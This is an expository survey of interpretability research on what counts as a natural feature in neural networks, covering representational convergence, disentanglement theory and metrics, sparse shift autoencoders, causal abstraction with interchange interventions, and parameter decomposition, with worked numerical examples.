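Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models' representations converge as the models become more capable, even if one learns from images and another from text, because they all approach the same statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis and tested it on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten other images with the closest activations in a vision model, and for each caption, the ten other captions with the closest activations in a language model. A larger share of these neighbours matched when the language model was better.

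Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that many similarity scores rise with model size for reasons unrelated to convergence. Activations with more dimensions look more alike by chance. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, so a high score by chance is more likely. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the images, then repeated the whole calculation to measure the similarity produced by chance alone.

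Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of models. One score, linear CKA, compares the similarities among all inputs at once. Its correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the score based on matching neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

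Models also agree on relations beyond those between close neighbours. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) connected all the inputs in each model by the shortest possible tree of links and counted the links that two models shared. This count also grew with capability after the same correction. As with close neighbours, the trend weakened when they required the linked inputs to be at similar distances in both models.

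Comparing models on more inputs tests whether they agree on finer distinctions. Among 1,024 inputs, the ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1%, and they may match only because nothing more similar is available. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched for neighbours among up to 15 million images and captions. The share that matched between the vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is still far above chance. Agreement between two models of the same kind of data held steady as the collection grew. In one example, the vision model's nearest neighbour for a car is another car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car in any pose. The researchers conclude that images and text lead to the same broad categories but different fine structure.

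This result supports "car" as a convergent feature, but it is only weak evidence against "car seen from the left". A car's pose is real, but captions seldom mention it. Two networks can converge only on what both kinds of data record, so a feature can be natural even if the networks don't converge on it.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is still no consensus on what the representations converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the apparent similarity may be spurious correlation, and that researchers also need to know what representations do within the system as a whole. A simpler limitation is that two models could match perfectly on these similarity scores without anyone being able to tell which directions are the features. Rotating a model's activations leaves all the distances between inputs unchanged, so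 the directions "cat" and "car" give exactly the same neighbours as "cat-and-car" and "car-minus-cat".

### Fit with human concepts

Researchers can also ask whether a feature matches a concept that people have. Peter Gärdenfors developed a geometric account of what makes human concepts natural. In a conceptual space, each dimension is a quality such as hue or brightness, and distance represents how different two things seem to people. He proposed that natural concepts occupy convex regions, which contain every point between any two of their members. For instance, any shade between two reds is red. With time added as a dimension, "grue" isn't convex, because the point halfway between an early green and a late blue is a blue-green that isn't grue.

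Convexity depends on the choice of dimensions, so someone who saw the world in terms of "grue" and "bleen" could construct a space in which "green" is not convex. Gärdenfors answers this by building the space from people's judgments of similarity, which makes convexity a standard for human concepts. Most of the evidence that natural concepts are convex comes from simple qualities such as colour. "Dog" combines shape, size, sound and behaviour, and it seems natural largely because these properties occur together. Many animals have all of them, and few have only half.

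Researchers learn little from applying the convexity test to a network's activations. In the original sparse autoencoder, each latent turns on for activations on one side of a flat boundary, and that region is always convex. A latent for "cat-and-car" therefore passes the test, just as a latent for "cat" does.

Most interpretability researchers use a more practical test and check whether a short description can predict when a feature is active. This resembles Lewis's rule about short definitions, but uses ordinary language instead of the vocabulary of physics. For example, "text in French" is enough to describe one latent, while a gerrymandered latent needs a list of exceptions.

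### How automated scoring works

People can't check descriptions for millions of latents, so researchers have language models do it. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the procedure in 2023, and most versions follow the same steps:

1. Run a large amount of text through the network and collect passages on which the latent is active.
2. Give these passages to a language model and ask it for a short description of what they have in common.
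3. Take new passages, including some on which the latent is inactive. Ask a language model that has only the description to predict how active the latent is on each.
4. Compare the predictions with the latent's real activity. The closer the match, the higher the score.

If the description is "text in French" and the language model correctly sorts 18 of 20 new passages, half of which activate the latent, the score is 90%, compared with 50% for guessing. The latent that also responds to German text about chemistry would get the same description and the same score unless the new passages included some of that text. Goodman's problem therefore remains, and the main protection against it is testing on a wide variety of passages.

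Images need a different procedure because many visual patterns are hard to put into words. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) scored each direction by the average similarity among the five images that activated it most. A separate vision network measured the similarity.

To check this measure, they simulated an earlier experiment with people. Participants had seen nine images that strongly activated a neuron and nine that hardly did, and then chose which of two new images would also activate it strongly. The simulation chose whichever new image was most similar to one of the nine strong ones. It matched people's choices moderately well in the network's early layers, scoring up to 0.71 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and less well in later layers. Researchers accept an imperfect substitute because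 experiments with people are expensive, and this one had cost $12,000.

Few latents get a very clear description. Ognev and colleagues rated descriptions for clarity, which measures whether text that fits the description activates the latent. In the four separate autoencoders, only 4% to 10% of latents reached 0.9 out of 1. The rest may be gerrymandered, or the language model may have described them badly, and the clarity score can't distinguish between these explanations. High scores also need careful interpretation, because latents from a network with random weights can get them.

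### What human concepts can miss

Some features that help a network predict correctly mean nothing to people. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues made adversarial examples that caused a classifier to mistake, for example, a dog for a cat. They labelled each image with the classifier's wrong answer and trained a new classifier on them. The labels looked wrong to a person, but the new classifier did well on ordinary images. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that distinguish cats from dogs.

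Separately trained networks often make the same mistakes on adversarial examples, which suggests that they share some of these patterns. Such features would meet the standard of convergence but not that of human concepts. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, cite this work to argue that researchers should define features as independent components of a model, whether or not people have a concept for them. They expect the mismatch between features and human concepts to grow as models surpass human abilities. A method that kept only features with good descriptions would then discard anything the model had learned that people did not already know.

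Familiar concepts can mislead researchers even when the right ones are easy to understand. The distinction between "my" and "your" discs in the Othello network is simple, but researchers had to think of it before they could train a probe to detect it. A low probe score may therefore mean only that nobody has yet proposed the right description.

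## The case for disentangled features

When two postcards share both a language and an animal, the conditions for a natural latent identify the pair but don't determine how to split it into features. Researchers who favour disentanglement say language and animal should be separate features, because the friend could change either one without changing the other.

A factor of variation is a quantity that can vary separately in the process behind the data. In a disentangled representation, each feature tracks only one factor, and a change in one factor changes only one feature. If cats and cars can each appear in a scene without the other, separate "cat" and "car" features meet this standard, but a "cat-and-car" feature does not, because it responds to both factors.

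The idea is older than deep learning. If two people talk at once in a room with two microphones, each microphone records a different weighted sum of the voices. Independent component analysis (ICA) recovers the voices from the recordings alone by looking for statistically independent components, meaning that the value of one carries no information about the other. Pierre Comon showed in 1994 that this method can recover the sources, though not their order or scale, if the mixing is linear and at most one source has a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution.

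Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, made disentangling a goal for neural networks. They observed that the factors behind real data tend to change independently, and that only a few change from one moment to the next. They also distinguished disentangling from invariance. A network that is invariant to lighting has lost information that a later task might need, while a disentangled network keeps that information separate from the other factors.

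### A definition based on symmetry

Researchers still disagreed about what counts as a factor and whether each factor should take up one dimension or several. In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) proposed an answer that starts from changes to the world.

Their example is a grid containing one object, which can step in four directions and shift its colour around a wheel of hues. If it steps off one edge, it reappears at the opposite edge. These changes form a mathematical group, because doing one after another gives a change in the same set and every change can be undone. The group splits into three subgroups, for horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour shifts. Each subgroup affects only one property of the object.

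Let w be the state of the world and f(w) the network's representation of it. The representation is disentangled if it splits into parts that each respond to only one subgroup, and if every change g satisfies

f(g · w) = g · f(w)

Moving the object and then computing its representation gives the same result as computing the representation first and then making the matching change to it.

This definition allows a feature to have several dimensions. It also rules out some separations that seem obvious, such as splitting an object's orientation in space into rotations around three axes. Turning an object 90 degrees around one axis and then 90 degrees around another gives a different result from doing the turns in the opposite order. The rotations around the three axes therefore do not form independent subgroups, and orientation has to stay a single feature.

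To apply the definition, someone must first choose how to split the group. If the grid is as many squares wide as there are hues, "step right and shift the hue" can replace "step right" as a basic move, and the matching features are then position and hue minus position. This is Goodman's problem of "green" and "grue". Higgins and colleagues call the split into position and colour natural, but leave how to find natural splits to later work.

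### The beta-VAE

The best-known attempt to learn disentangled features without labels is the beta-VAE, a variant of the variational autoencoder (VAE). Like a sparse autoencoder, a VAE has an encoder and a decoder, but its code is noisy. For each image x, the encoder gives every unit of the code a mean and a spread, and the decoder rebuilds the image from a random draw z. Training maximizes

E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

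The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second measures how far the encoder's distribution for the image, q(z|x), departs from a fixed distribution p(z) of independent Gaussian noise. A unit that matches the noise for every image adds no penalty but carries no information about the image, so this term limits how much information the code can hold. An ordinary VAE has β = 1, and a beta-VAE usually has a larger value.

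Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, trained an ordinary VAE and a β-VAE with β = 150 on pictures of a blob that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. The ordinary VAE spread these two factors over four units, while the β-VAE used two.

They suggested that this happens because some factors help reconstruction more than others. The noise in each unit is independent, so a network has to put position and size in different units to store position more precisely. To test part of this idea, they gave a model the true factors of simple white shapes and a limited capacity for passing them on. Below 5 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), the model used all its capacity for position. It began to encode size at around 6 nats, and shape and rotation at higher capacities.

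The argument does not explain why a model would separate two factors that improve reconstruction equally, and the model in this test always divided its capacity equally between horizontal and vertical position. A large β also makes reconstructions worse. Burgess and colleagues therefore proposed raising the capacity gradually during training.

### Why unlabelled data is not enough

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can be sure of finding disentangled features from unlabelled data alone. The core of the proof needs only two factors, s₁ and s₂, say the size and brightness of a shape. Suppose they are independent and each has a standard Gaussian distribution. Their joint density is

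p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2)

This depends only on the distance from the origin. Now rotate the factors by 45 degrees:

t₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

t₂ = (s₂ − s₁)/√2

Since t₁² + t₂² = s₁² + s₂², the new pair has the same density. So t₁ and t₂ are also independent standard Gaussians, although each mixes size with brightness.

A process g turns the factors s into images x = g(s). Another process, which rotates the rotated factors t back into s and then applies g, produces the same images with the same probabilities. Someone who sees only the images therefore cannot tell whether the world varies in size and brightness or in "large and bright" and "bright but small". A code that is disentangled for one description is entangled for the other. The same argument works for other angles, so there are infinitely many such descriptions.

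Locatello and colleagues extend the proof to any independent factors with a probability density. They stretch each factor separately until it is Gaussian, rotate the factors together, and then undo the stretching. The new factors have the original distribution, but each depends on all the old ones. Requiring independent features therefore does not rule out the rotated dictionaries that reconstruction already allows.

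The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real data may have structure that a method can exploit. Locatello and colleagues conclude that a method needs assumptions that favour some solutions over others and that suit the data.

### The experiment with 12,000 models

They then tested whether the assumptions built into existing methods were good enough in practice. They trained six methods, including the beta-VAE, at six strengths of the disentangling penalty, on seven sets of images with known factors. They repeated each combination with 50 random seeds, which set the starting weights and other random parts of training. They scored the resulting 12,600 models with six measures of disentanglement.

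The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. Because of the seed, a run with a bad setting often scored higher than a run with a good one.

A researcher without labels would also need a way to recognize the good runs. Reconstruction error and the other quantities available during training were not consistently related to disentanglement. Settings chosen on one data set did at least as well as randomly chosen settings 80.7% of the time when tested with a new seed on the same data set and measure. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when both the data set and the measure changed.

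Five of the six measures gave rankings that were strongly correlated on some data sets and mildly correlated on others, while the rankings from the sixth, Modularity, did not correlate with the rest. A method could therefore look better or worse depending on which measure a researcher picked.

Locatello and colleagues also found no reliable sign that more disentangled codes let a classifier learn from fewer examples. This is weak evidence about the value of disentanglement, because few of the models were well disentangled. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), they cite other work that found benefits for fairness and abstract visual reasoning.

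### What makes the factors identifiable

A representation is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it, up to trivial changes such as reordering and rescaling. Each way of making a representation identifiable breaks the symmetry in the Gaussian example.

ICA relies on non-Gaussian sources. If s₁ and s₂ are each uniform between −1 and 1, their values fill a square, and rotating by 45 degrees turns the square into a diamond. The largest possible t₁ is 1.41, at a corner of the diamond where t₂ must be zero. Knowing t₁ therefore gives information about t₂, so the rotated pair is no longer independent and ICA can reject it. This works only for linear mixing, because the stretching trick defeats ICA when the mixing is nonlinear. Bengio and colleagues doubted that linear mixing could adequately describe complex real data.

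An auxiliary variable, such as the time or place of an observation, can help even when the mixing is nonlinear. Suppose s₁ has a variance of 4 by day and 1 by night, and s₂ the reverse. The covariance of the rotated pair, t₁ and t₂, is then −1.5 by day and +1.5 by night. If half the observations come from each, the covariances cancel and t₁ and t₂ look uncorrelated, but separating the observations by time of day reveals the dependence.

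Another way to find the true factors is to compare pairs of examples and prefer the description in which fewer factors change. If two pictures differ only in size, the true factors change by (1, 0) and the rotated ones by (0.71, −0.71), so this preference selects the true factors. The assumption, called sparse changes, is based on Bengio and colleagues' observation that few factors change at a time.

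Interventions go further, because the researcher sets one factor and observes what changes. Higgins and colleagues expected learners to discover natural splits by acting on the world, and a follow-up paper is titled *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019). Joshi, Mueller and colleagues note in *Position* (2026) that causal representation learning, which tries to recover causal variables from data, typically needs observations from several interventions.

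### Measuring disentanglement

The two most common scores for disentanglement both compare a learned code with known factors. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each factor with a different unit, choosing the pairing with the highest total correlation:

MCC = (1/d) max Σ |corr(sᵢ, zₚ₍ᵢ₎)|

Here d is the number of factors, p(i) is the unit paired with factor i, and the maximum is over all pairings. A perfect code scores 1. The code that mixes two independent factors by a 45-degree rotation still scores 0.71, although no rotation entangles them more.

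Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, introduced three scores, known together as DCI. A researcher first trains a model to predict each factor from the code and records how important each unit is for each prediction. Disentanglement then measures whether a unit matters for only one factor. If pⱼ is the share of a unit's importance that goes to factor j, out of K factors, the unit scores

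D = 1 + Σ pⱼ log_K pⱼ

which is one minus the entropy of the shares. For a feature whose importance is split 0.9 to 0.1 between two factors, the entropy is 0.469 and D is 0.531. A small leak is thus enough to cost the feature nearly half its score. An even split gives 0. The score for the whole code is an average in which important units count for more.

Completeness uses the same formula in the other direction to check whether a factor depends on only one unit. A factor that depends equally on two units out of four scores 0.5. Informativeness is how accurately the code predicts the factors. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2023) connects these scores to identifiability by showing that if all three are perfect, the code recovers every factor, up to reordering and a separate invertible transformation of each one.

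In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested the scores on codes they had built by hand, so that they knew the right answer. Every score failed in at least one common situation.

Correlated factors inflate the MCC. If one unit equals 2s₁ + s₂ and another equals s₁ + 2s₂, the MCC is 0.89 when the factors are independent and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9, although the code is equally mixed in both cases. The MCC also counts only matched pairs, so a code that kept only one of ten factors scored a perfect 1. Finally, the MCC penalizes spreading a factor across several units, even when this is harmless. A code that stores an angle as its sine and cosine loses no information, but neither unit correlates perfectly with the angle.

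Large codes can also inflate scores, which matters for sparse autoencoders because they have thousands of latents. The disentanglement score of one linearly mixed code rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of units grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors. With many units and few examples, some unit will also match any factor by chance. Random noise had an MCC of 0.83 when there were only twice as many examples as units. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues approximate this effect as √(2 ln m / n) for m units and n examples, which gives about 0.24 for 4,096 units and 300 examples. They advise researchers to report the score of a random code next to that of their own.

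### When the network is already trained

The beta-VAE's designers were training a new network, so they could push it towards disentangled features. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Isolation to Entanglement* that interpretability researchers instead study networks that already exist. If such a network's features are correlated, arranged in a hierarchy or mixed together, a disentangled description of it is false.

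Suppose a network that sorts customer emails has learned a single feature for angry complaints about delivery. Anger and delivery are separate factors in the world, so a method that reports two features, "angry" and "about delivery", describes the emails correctly but misdescribes the network.

There is not always a single correct list of factors, either. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues describe an electrical circuit that has four measurable quantities: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current determine voltage, so only two of the four can vary freely. A list of all four and a list of just temperature and current are both correct, and the choice depends on the task. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) makes the similar point that no representation can cleanly separate two human concepts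 that are themselves entangled.

Disentanglement also varies from layer to layer. *Capsule Lens* (2026) reports that several vision networks separate concepts much more sharply in their final layers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, concepts in text became more entangled in later layers, especially concepts concerning individual words. A method that forced every layer into a disentangled form would hide this difference.

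Theory gives some reason to expect trained networks to keep factors in a recoverable form. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) studies networks trained to classify inputs whose labels depend on hidden factors in a simple way. If a layer has at least as many dimensions as the labels depend on, the part of the best representation that affects the classification is a linear function of the factors. With fewer dimensions, the best representation is generally nonlinear. In simulations where the labels depended on eight dimensions, nonlinear encoders lost their advantage once the layer had eight.

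A linear function of the factors can still mix them. Zhou and Klindt prove that, under some assumptions about the data, each neuron tracks one factor if activations cannot be negative, training favours small activations, and there are exactly as many neurons as factors. We have no reason to expect the numbers to match exactly in a language model. Their other approach allows more factors than dimensions but requires sparse factors and the spark condition from compressed sensing. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) presents a method for language models that is guaranteed to recover concepts only up to linear mixtures, and the paper describes recovering individual concepts as substantially harder.

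### Sparse shift autoencoders

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of sparse changes to trained language models. A sparse shift autoencoder encodes the difference between the activations for two texts. One example pairs "pretty pink round matte frame" with "ugly grey round metallic frame". Each text involves five concepts, but only three change.

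The method assumes the linear representation hypothesis, so that a change in concepts produces a proportional change in the activation:

x′ − x = A(s′ − s)

Here x and x′ are the two activations, s and s′ are the concepts behind them, and the columns of A are the concepts' directions. As in an ordinary sparse autoencoder, an encoder maps each difference between activations to a sparse code, and a decoder rebuilds the difference from that code. The formal constraint limits the average number of nonzero entries in the code, but in practice the researchers limit its L1 norm.

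Reconstruction alone identifies the changes only up to a linear mixture. Sparsity removes the mixture, because any mixing other than reordering and rescaling makes the codes less sparse on average. The guarantee requires the directions of the varying concepts to be linearly independent, so there can be no more of these concepts than the activation has dimensions. It also requires that, for each concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed together include changes in every other concept. No pair has to differ in only one concept. With three concepts, for example, it is enough for two to change in each pair, as long as every combination of two occurs.

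Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B to compare the method with GemmaScope, a public set of ordinary sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, and with linear probes trained on labels. The table gives the MCC for five of their data sets.

| Data set | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words that change only in language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two correlated concepts, one changing at a time | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
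| TruthfulQA (true and false answers) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal of requests | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The advantage is large for the correlated concepts, where, in theory, it should matter most. It shrinks on the more realistic data, and for refusal it is smaller than the variation between runs. Where labels exist, using them still gives much better results for sycophancy and refusal. In Mueller and colleagues' tests with controlled correlations, sparse shift autoencoders also did better than most other unsupervised methods, though not better than GemmaScope on Gemma.

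The experiments also depart from the theorem, which assumes a code with exactly one entry for each varying concept. Nobody knows that number for ordinary text, so the researchers made the code as long as the activation. When they tested codes longer than the theorem allows, the MCC fell substantially while steering accuracy improved. They suggest that in practice any two texts from a data set can be paired, but two random paragraphs differ in many ways, and the varying concepts could easily outnumber the activation's dimensions.

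The pairs also determine which concepts the method can separate. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues give the example of texts in which sentiment and topic always change together. The method cannot separate the two, even if the network represents them as two features. To separate them, a researcher would need texts in which one changes without the other, and would have to suspect that the two are distinct before looking for such texts.

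## The case for features the network computes with

A network's computation can show whether it represents two properties as one feature or two, even when the properties always change together in the available texts. In the network that sorts customer emails, for example, a researcher could try to change how an activation represents anger without changing how it represents the delivery complaint. The network computes with two features if later layers then process the email as a calm one about delivery, and with one if the researcher can only switch both properties on or off together.

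Researchers who take this view accept a feature because of its role in the network's computation, even if it is active on most inputs, matches no human concept or mixes two factors of the world.

### Five meanings of "monosemantic"

Many researchers say they are looking for monosemantic units, but they don't all mean the same thing. A 2026 position paper, *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, identifies five criteria that researchers use to decide whether a unit has a single meaning:

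- The unit is active on a coherent set of inputs.
- It reliably detects a particular concept.
- A short description in ordinary language captures its behaviour.
- It plays a single causal role in the network's computation.
- Nobody can split it into smaller components.

The available scores measure different criteria, and a unit can meet one and fail another. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) tests for coherent inputs, giving a latent a high score if the images that activate it also activate many of the same other latents. A latent for "cat-and-car" could score well, since pictures containing both have a lot in common. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, instead measure how well a unit's activations separate one concept from another.

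*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) points out that scores based on descriptions can be as high for a latent for five unrelated concepts as for a latent for one, as long as the description lists all five. Frequently active latents benefit most, because the language model writing their descriptions sees more examples of them.

Counting the features a neuron responds to is easy only when the features are known. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) used small networks with artificial features and scored each neuron by dividing its strongest response by the sum of its responses to all features. A neuron that responds with strength 8 to one feature, 2 to another and 0 to the rest scores 0.8, and the paper generally required a score above 0.999 to call a neuron monosemantic. Nobody can compute this score for a language model, because its features aren't known.

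*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that only two criteria define monosemanticity. A unit must correspond to a single causally relevant variable in the network's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail, or grain. The other criteria either provide inconclusive evidence or describe properties that make a unit easier for people to understand.

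By this standard, even the neuron for cat faces and car fronts could be monosemantic if later layers used it only as a signal for "cat or car" and treating cats and cars separately added nothing to the explanation. That is unlikely in a network that labels cats and cars differently, but the only way to find out is to examine how later layers use the neuron.

### Testing an algorithm by swapping activations

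Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated network. The algorithm consists of a few variables and rules for computing each one from the others. A researcher matches each variable with a part of the network. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as making the matching change in the network.

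The usual test is the interchange intervention. Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. A researcher suspects that it first computes s = a + b, stores s in a certain group of neurons, and then adds c. The test has four steps:

1. Run the network on a base input, such as 1, 2 and 3. It answers 6.
2. Run it on a source input, such as 4, 5 and 7, and record the activations of the chosen neurons. If the researcher is right, these neurons now represent 9.
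3. Run the network on the base input again, but replace the activations of those neurons with the recorded ones. Let the later layers finish the computation.
4. Compare the answer with the algorithm's prediction, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

An answer of 12 supports the hypothesis. An answer of 6 would suggest that later layers do not use these neurons, an answer of 13 that the neurons hold b + c, and an answer of 16 that they already hold the total. Researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs and report the share of tests in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. They call this share the interchange intervention accuracy.

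The test is stricter than probing. A probe might decode a + b accurately from neurons that have no effect on the answer, but swapping those neurons' activations would leave the answer at 6.

### Distributed alignment search

Swapping single neurons fails when the network stores a variable along a direction that spans several neurons. Suppose one neuron holds s + c, which later layers use as the answer, and another holds s − c. Their activations are (6, 0) for the base input, where s = 3 and c = 3, and (16, 2) for the source input, where s = 9 and c = 7. Replacing only s with its source value should give 9 + 3 = 12, but swapping the first neuron gives 16 and swapping the second leaves the answer at 6.

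Rotating the axes by 45 degrees solves the problem, because one of the new coordinates is proportional to s and the other to c. If the researcher swaps only the coordinate for s and then rotates back, the activations become (12, 6) and the answer is 12.

Distributed alignment search, a method from Atticus Geiger and colleagues, finds such a rotation automatically. The researcher chooses how many rotated coordinates to assign to each variable. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation, but not the network, until swapping those coordinates produces the answers the algorithm predicts. The researcher can then use new pairs of inputs to test whether the rotation works beyond the examples used to find it.

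Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, repeated one of Geiger's experiments. Their network, which had three layers of 16 neurons, received four short vectors and had to decide whether the statements "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" had the same truth value. The natural algorithm has a variable for each statement. Rotations that swapped the two variables worked well in the early layers but much less well in the third. A researcher might conclude that the network has largely combined the two comparisons by then.

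### Splitting the weights

An interchange intervention can only test an algorithm that somebody has already proposed. Parameter decomposition needs no such proposal, and looks for the parts of a computation in the weights instead of the activations. Braun and colleagues introduced the approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). They reasoned that the weights are the natural place to look because training encodes a network's mechanisms there.

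The method treats all the weights as one long vector and splits it into components, which are vectors of the same length. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which presents a more scalable version, lists three criteria for a good split:

- Faithfulness: the components add up to the network's original weights.
- Minimality: the network needs as few components as possible for any one input.
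- Simplicity: each component uses as little computational machinery as possible.

Minimality is a kind of sparsity, but it concerns how many parts of the network an input requires, whereas sparsity in a sparse autoencoder concerns how many parts are needed to describe an activation. Without the simplicity criterion, the best option would be to leave the network whole, because a single component containing the entire network is perfectly faithful and is the only one any input requires.

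Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a complete, though small, language model. They divide each matrix of weights W into simple pieces called subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent reads along one direction, v, and writes along another, u. If the dot product of v and the incoming activation is 3, the subcomponent adds 3u to the output. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition. An extra component holds whatever part of the weight matrix the subcomponents don't capture.

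A second network estimates how necessary each subcomponent is for each input, on a scale from 0 to 1. The unneeded subcomponents must then be removable in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the model's output much. Removing them all at once would be too weak a test, because their effects can cancel. If one subcomponent adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the output by 5, so the network is computing with both. There are too many combinations to try, so training uses random ones and ones that an optimizer picks to change the output the most.

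This requirement also discourages the method from splitting "the" into "the in physics", "the in law" and so on. If many narrow subcomponents did the work of one broad one, turning the unneeded ones back on would make the output much too large. Bushnaq and colleagues checked this by training with four limits on the number of subcomponents. The largest limit was eight times the smallest, but the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. They compared this with transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that predict a layer's output from its input, and found that the number of latents in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

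A toy network shows why the method needs a further penalty that favors simplicity. The network fits 64 small circuits, in eight groups of eight, into layers of 21 neurons, and only one circuit is active at a time. Because the circuits in a group share the same input neurons or the same output neurons, their combined weights still have one read direction and one write direction. Splitting the network into eight subcomponents, one for each group, is therefore as faithful as splitting it into 64, and either split needs only one subcomponent per input.

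Bushnaq and colleagues break the tie with a penalty on how often a subcomponent is needed. A subcomponent needed on f inputs costs, up to a constant,

f log₂(1 + f)

If each circuit is active on 100 inputs, one subcomponent for a whole group of eight circuits has a penalty of 800 × log₂ 801, or about 7,717. Eight separate subcomponents have a total penalty of 800 × log₂ 101, or about 5,327, so training favours the separate circuits.

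The language model had four layers and 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, of which 205 were needed for an average token. Transformers move information between tokens through units called attention heads, which researchers had usually studied one at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of subcomponents that directs attention to recent tokens across several heads. Removing the interaction between the two destroyed this attention in every head that had a moderate or strong amount of it.

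They also traced how the model predicts a closing angle bracket after an opening bracket and two variables. Removing two subcomponents lowered the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.046. The number of subcomponents in the explanation depended heavily on the test. Fourteen were enough to predict the bracket when all the others were off, but they failed completely when an optimizer could turn others partly on. A set that had to withstand this interference, on a slightly shorter text, contained 162 subcomponents.

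The decomposition is a rough approximation. With only the needed subcomponents, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. The decomposition held up moderately well when the optimizer had 20 steps to find a damaging combination, but not at all when it had 160. Bushnaq and colleagues also edited one subcomponent by hand to make the model turn emoticons into surprised faces. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects, even though they had picked a task that looked favourable to their method.

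### Several explanations can pass the same tests

Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) found that causal tests can fail to identify a single explanation of a network. They used networks that compute simple logical functions and are small enough for researchers to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits within a network could each reproduce its behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the causal tests on the same network, and the same algorithm could match different parts of it.

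This can happen in the addition task if a network keeps a, b and c in three separate neurons and adds all three at once in the next layer. With the same inputs as before, swapping the neurons for a and b gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, as the algorithm (a + b) + c predicts. Swapping the neurons for b and c gives 1 + 5 + 7 = 13, as a + (b + c) predicts. Swapping those for a and c gives 4 + 2 + 7 = 13, as (a + c) + b predicts. All three algorithms would score 100% on every pair of inputs, but all three are wrong about the network, because each adds a different two numbers first and the network adds all three at once.

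### Flexible maps can fit almost any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues raise a more general objection. Distributed alignment search maps activations to variables with a rotation, which is linear, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear maps. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, if any invertible map is allowed, any algorithm that solves a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it. The most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer has activations leading to each possible answer.

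The proof builds a map that works like an answer key. Every input has its own activation, so the map can treat each input separately. For each possible swap, it sends the swapped variables to an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. There are always enough such activations, because infinitely many lead to each answer and they outnumber the possible swaps. The map therefore contains the algorithm, and the network only has to be able to produce the answers.

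Such a map might exist in theory but be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one by replacing the rotation with a small invertible neural network. In the task with four vectors, accuracy no longer fell in the third layer. That drop had seemed to show that the network had combined its two comparisons. They also reached more than 80% accuracy on networks with random weights.

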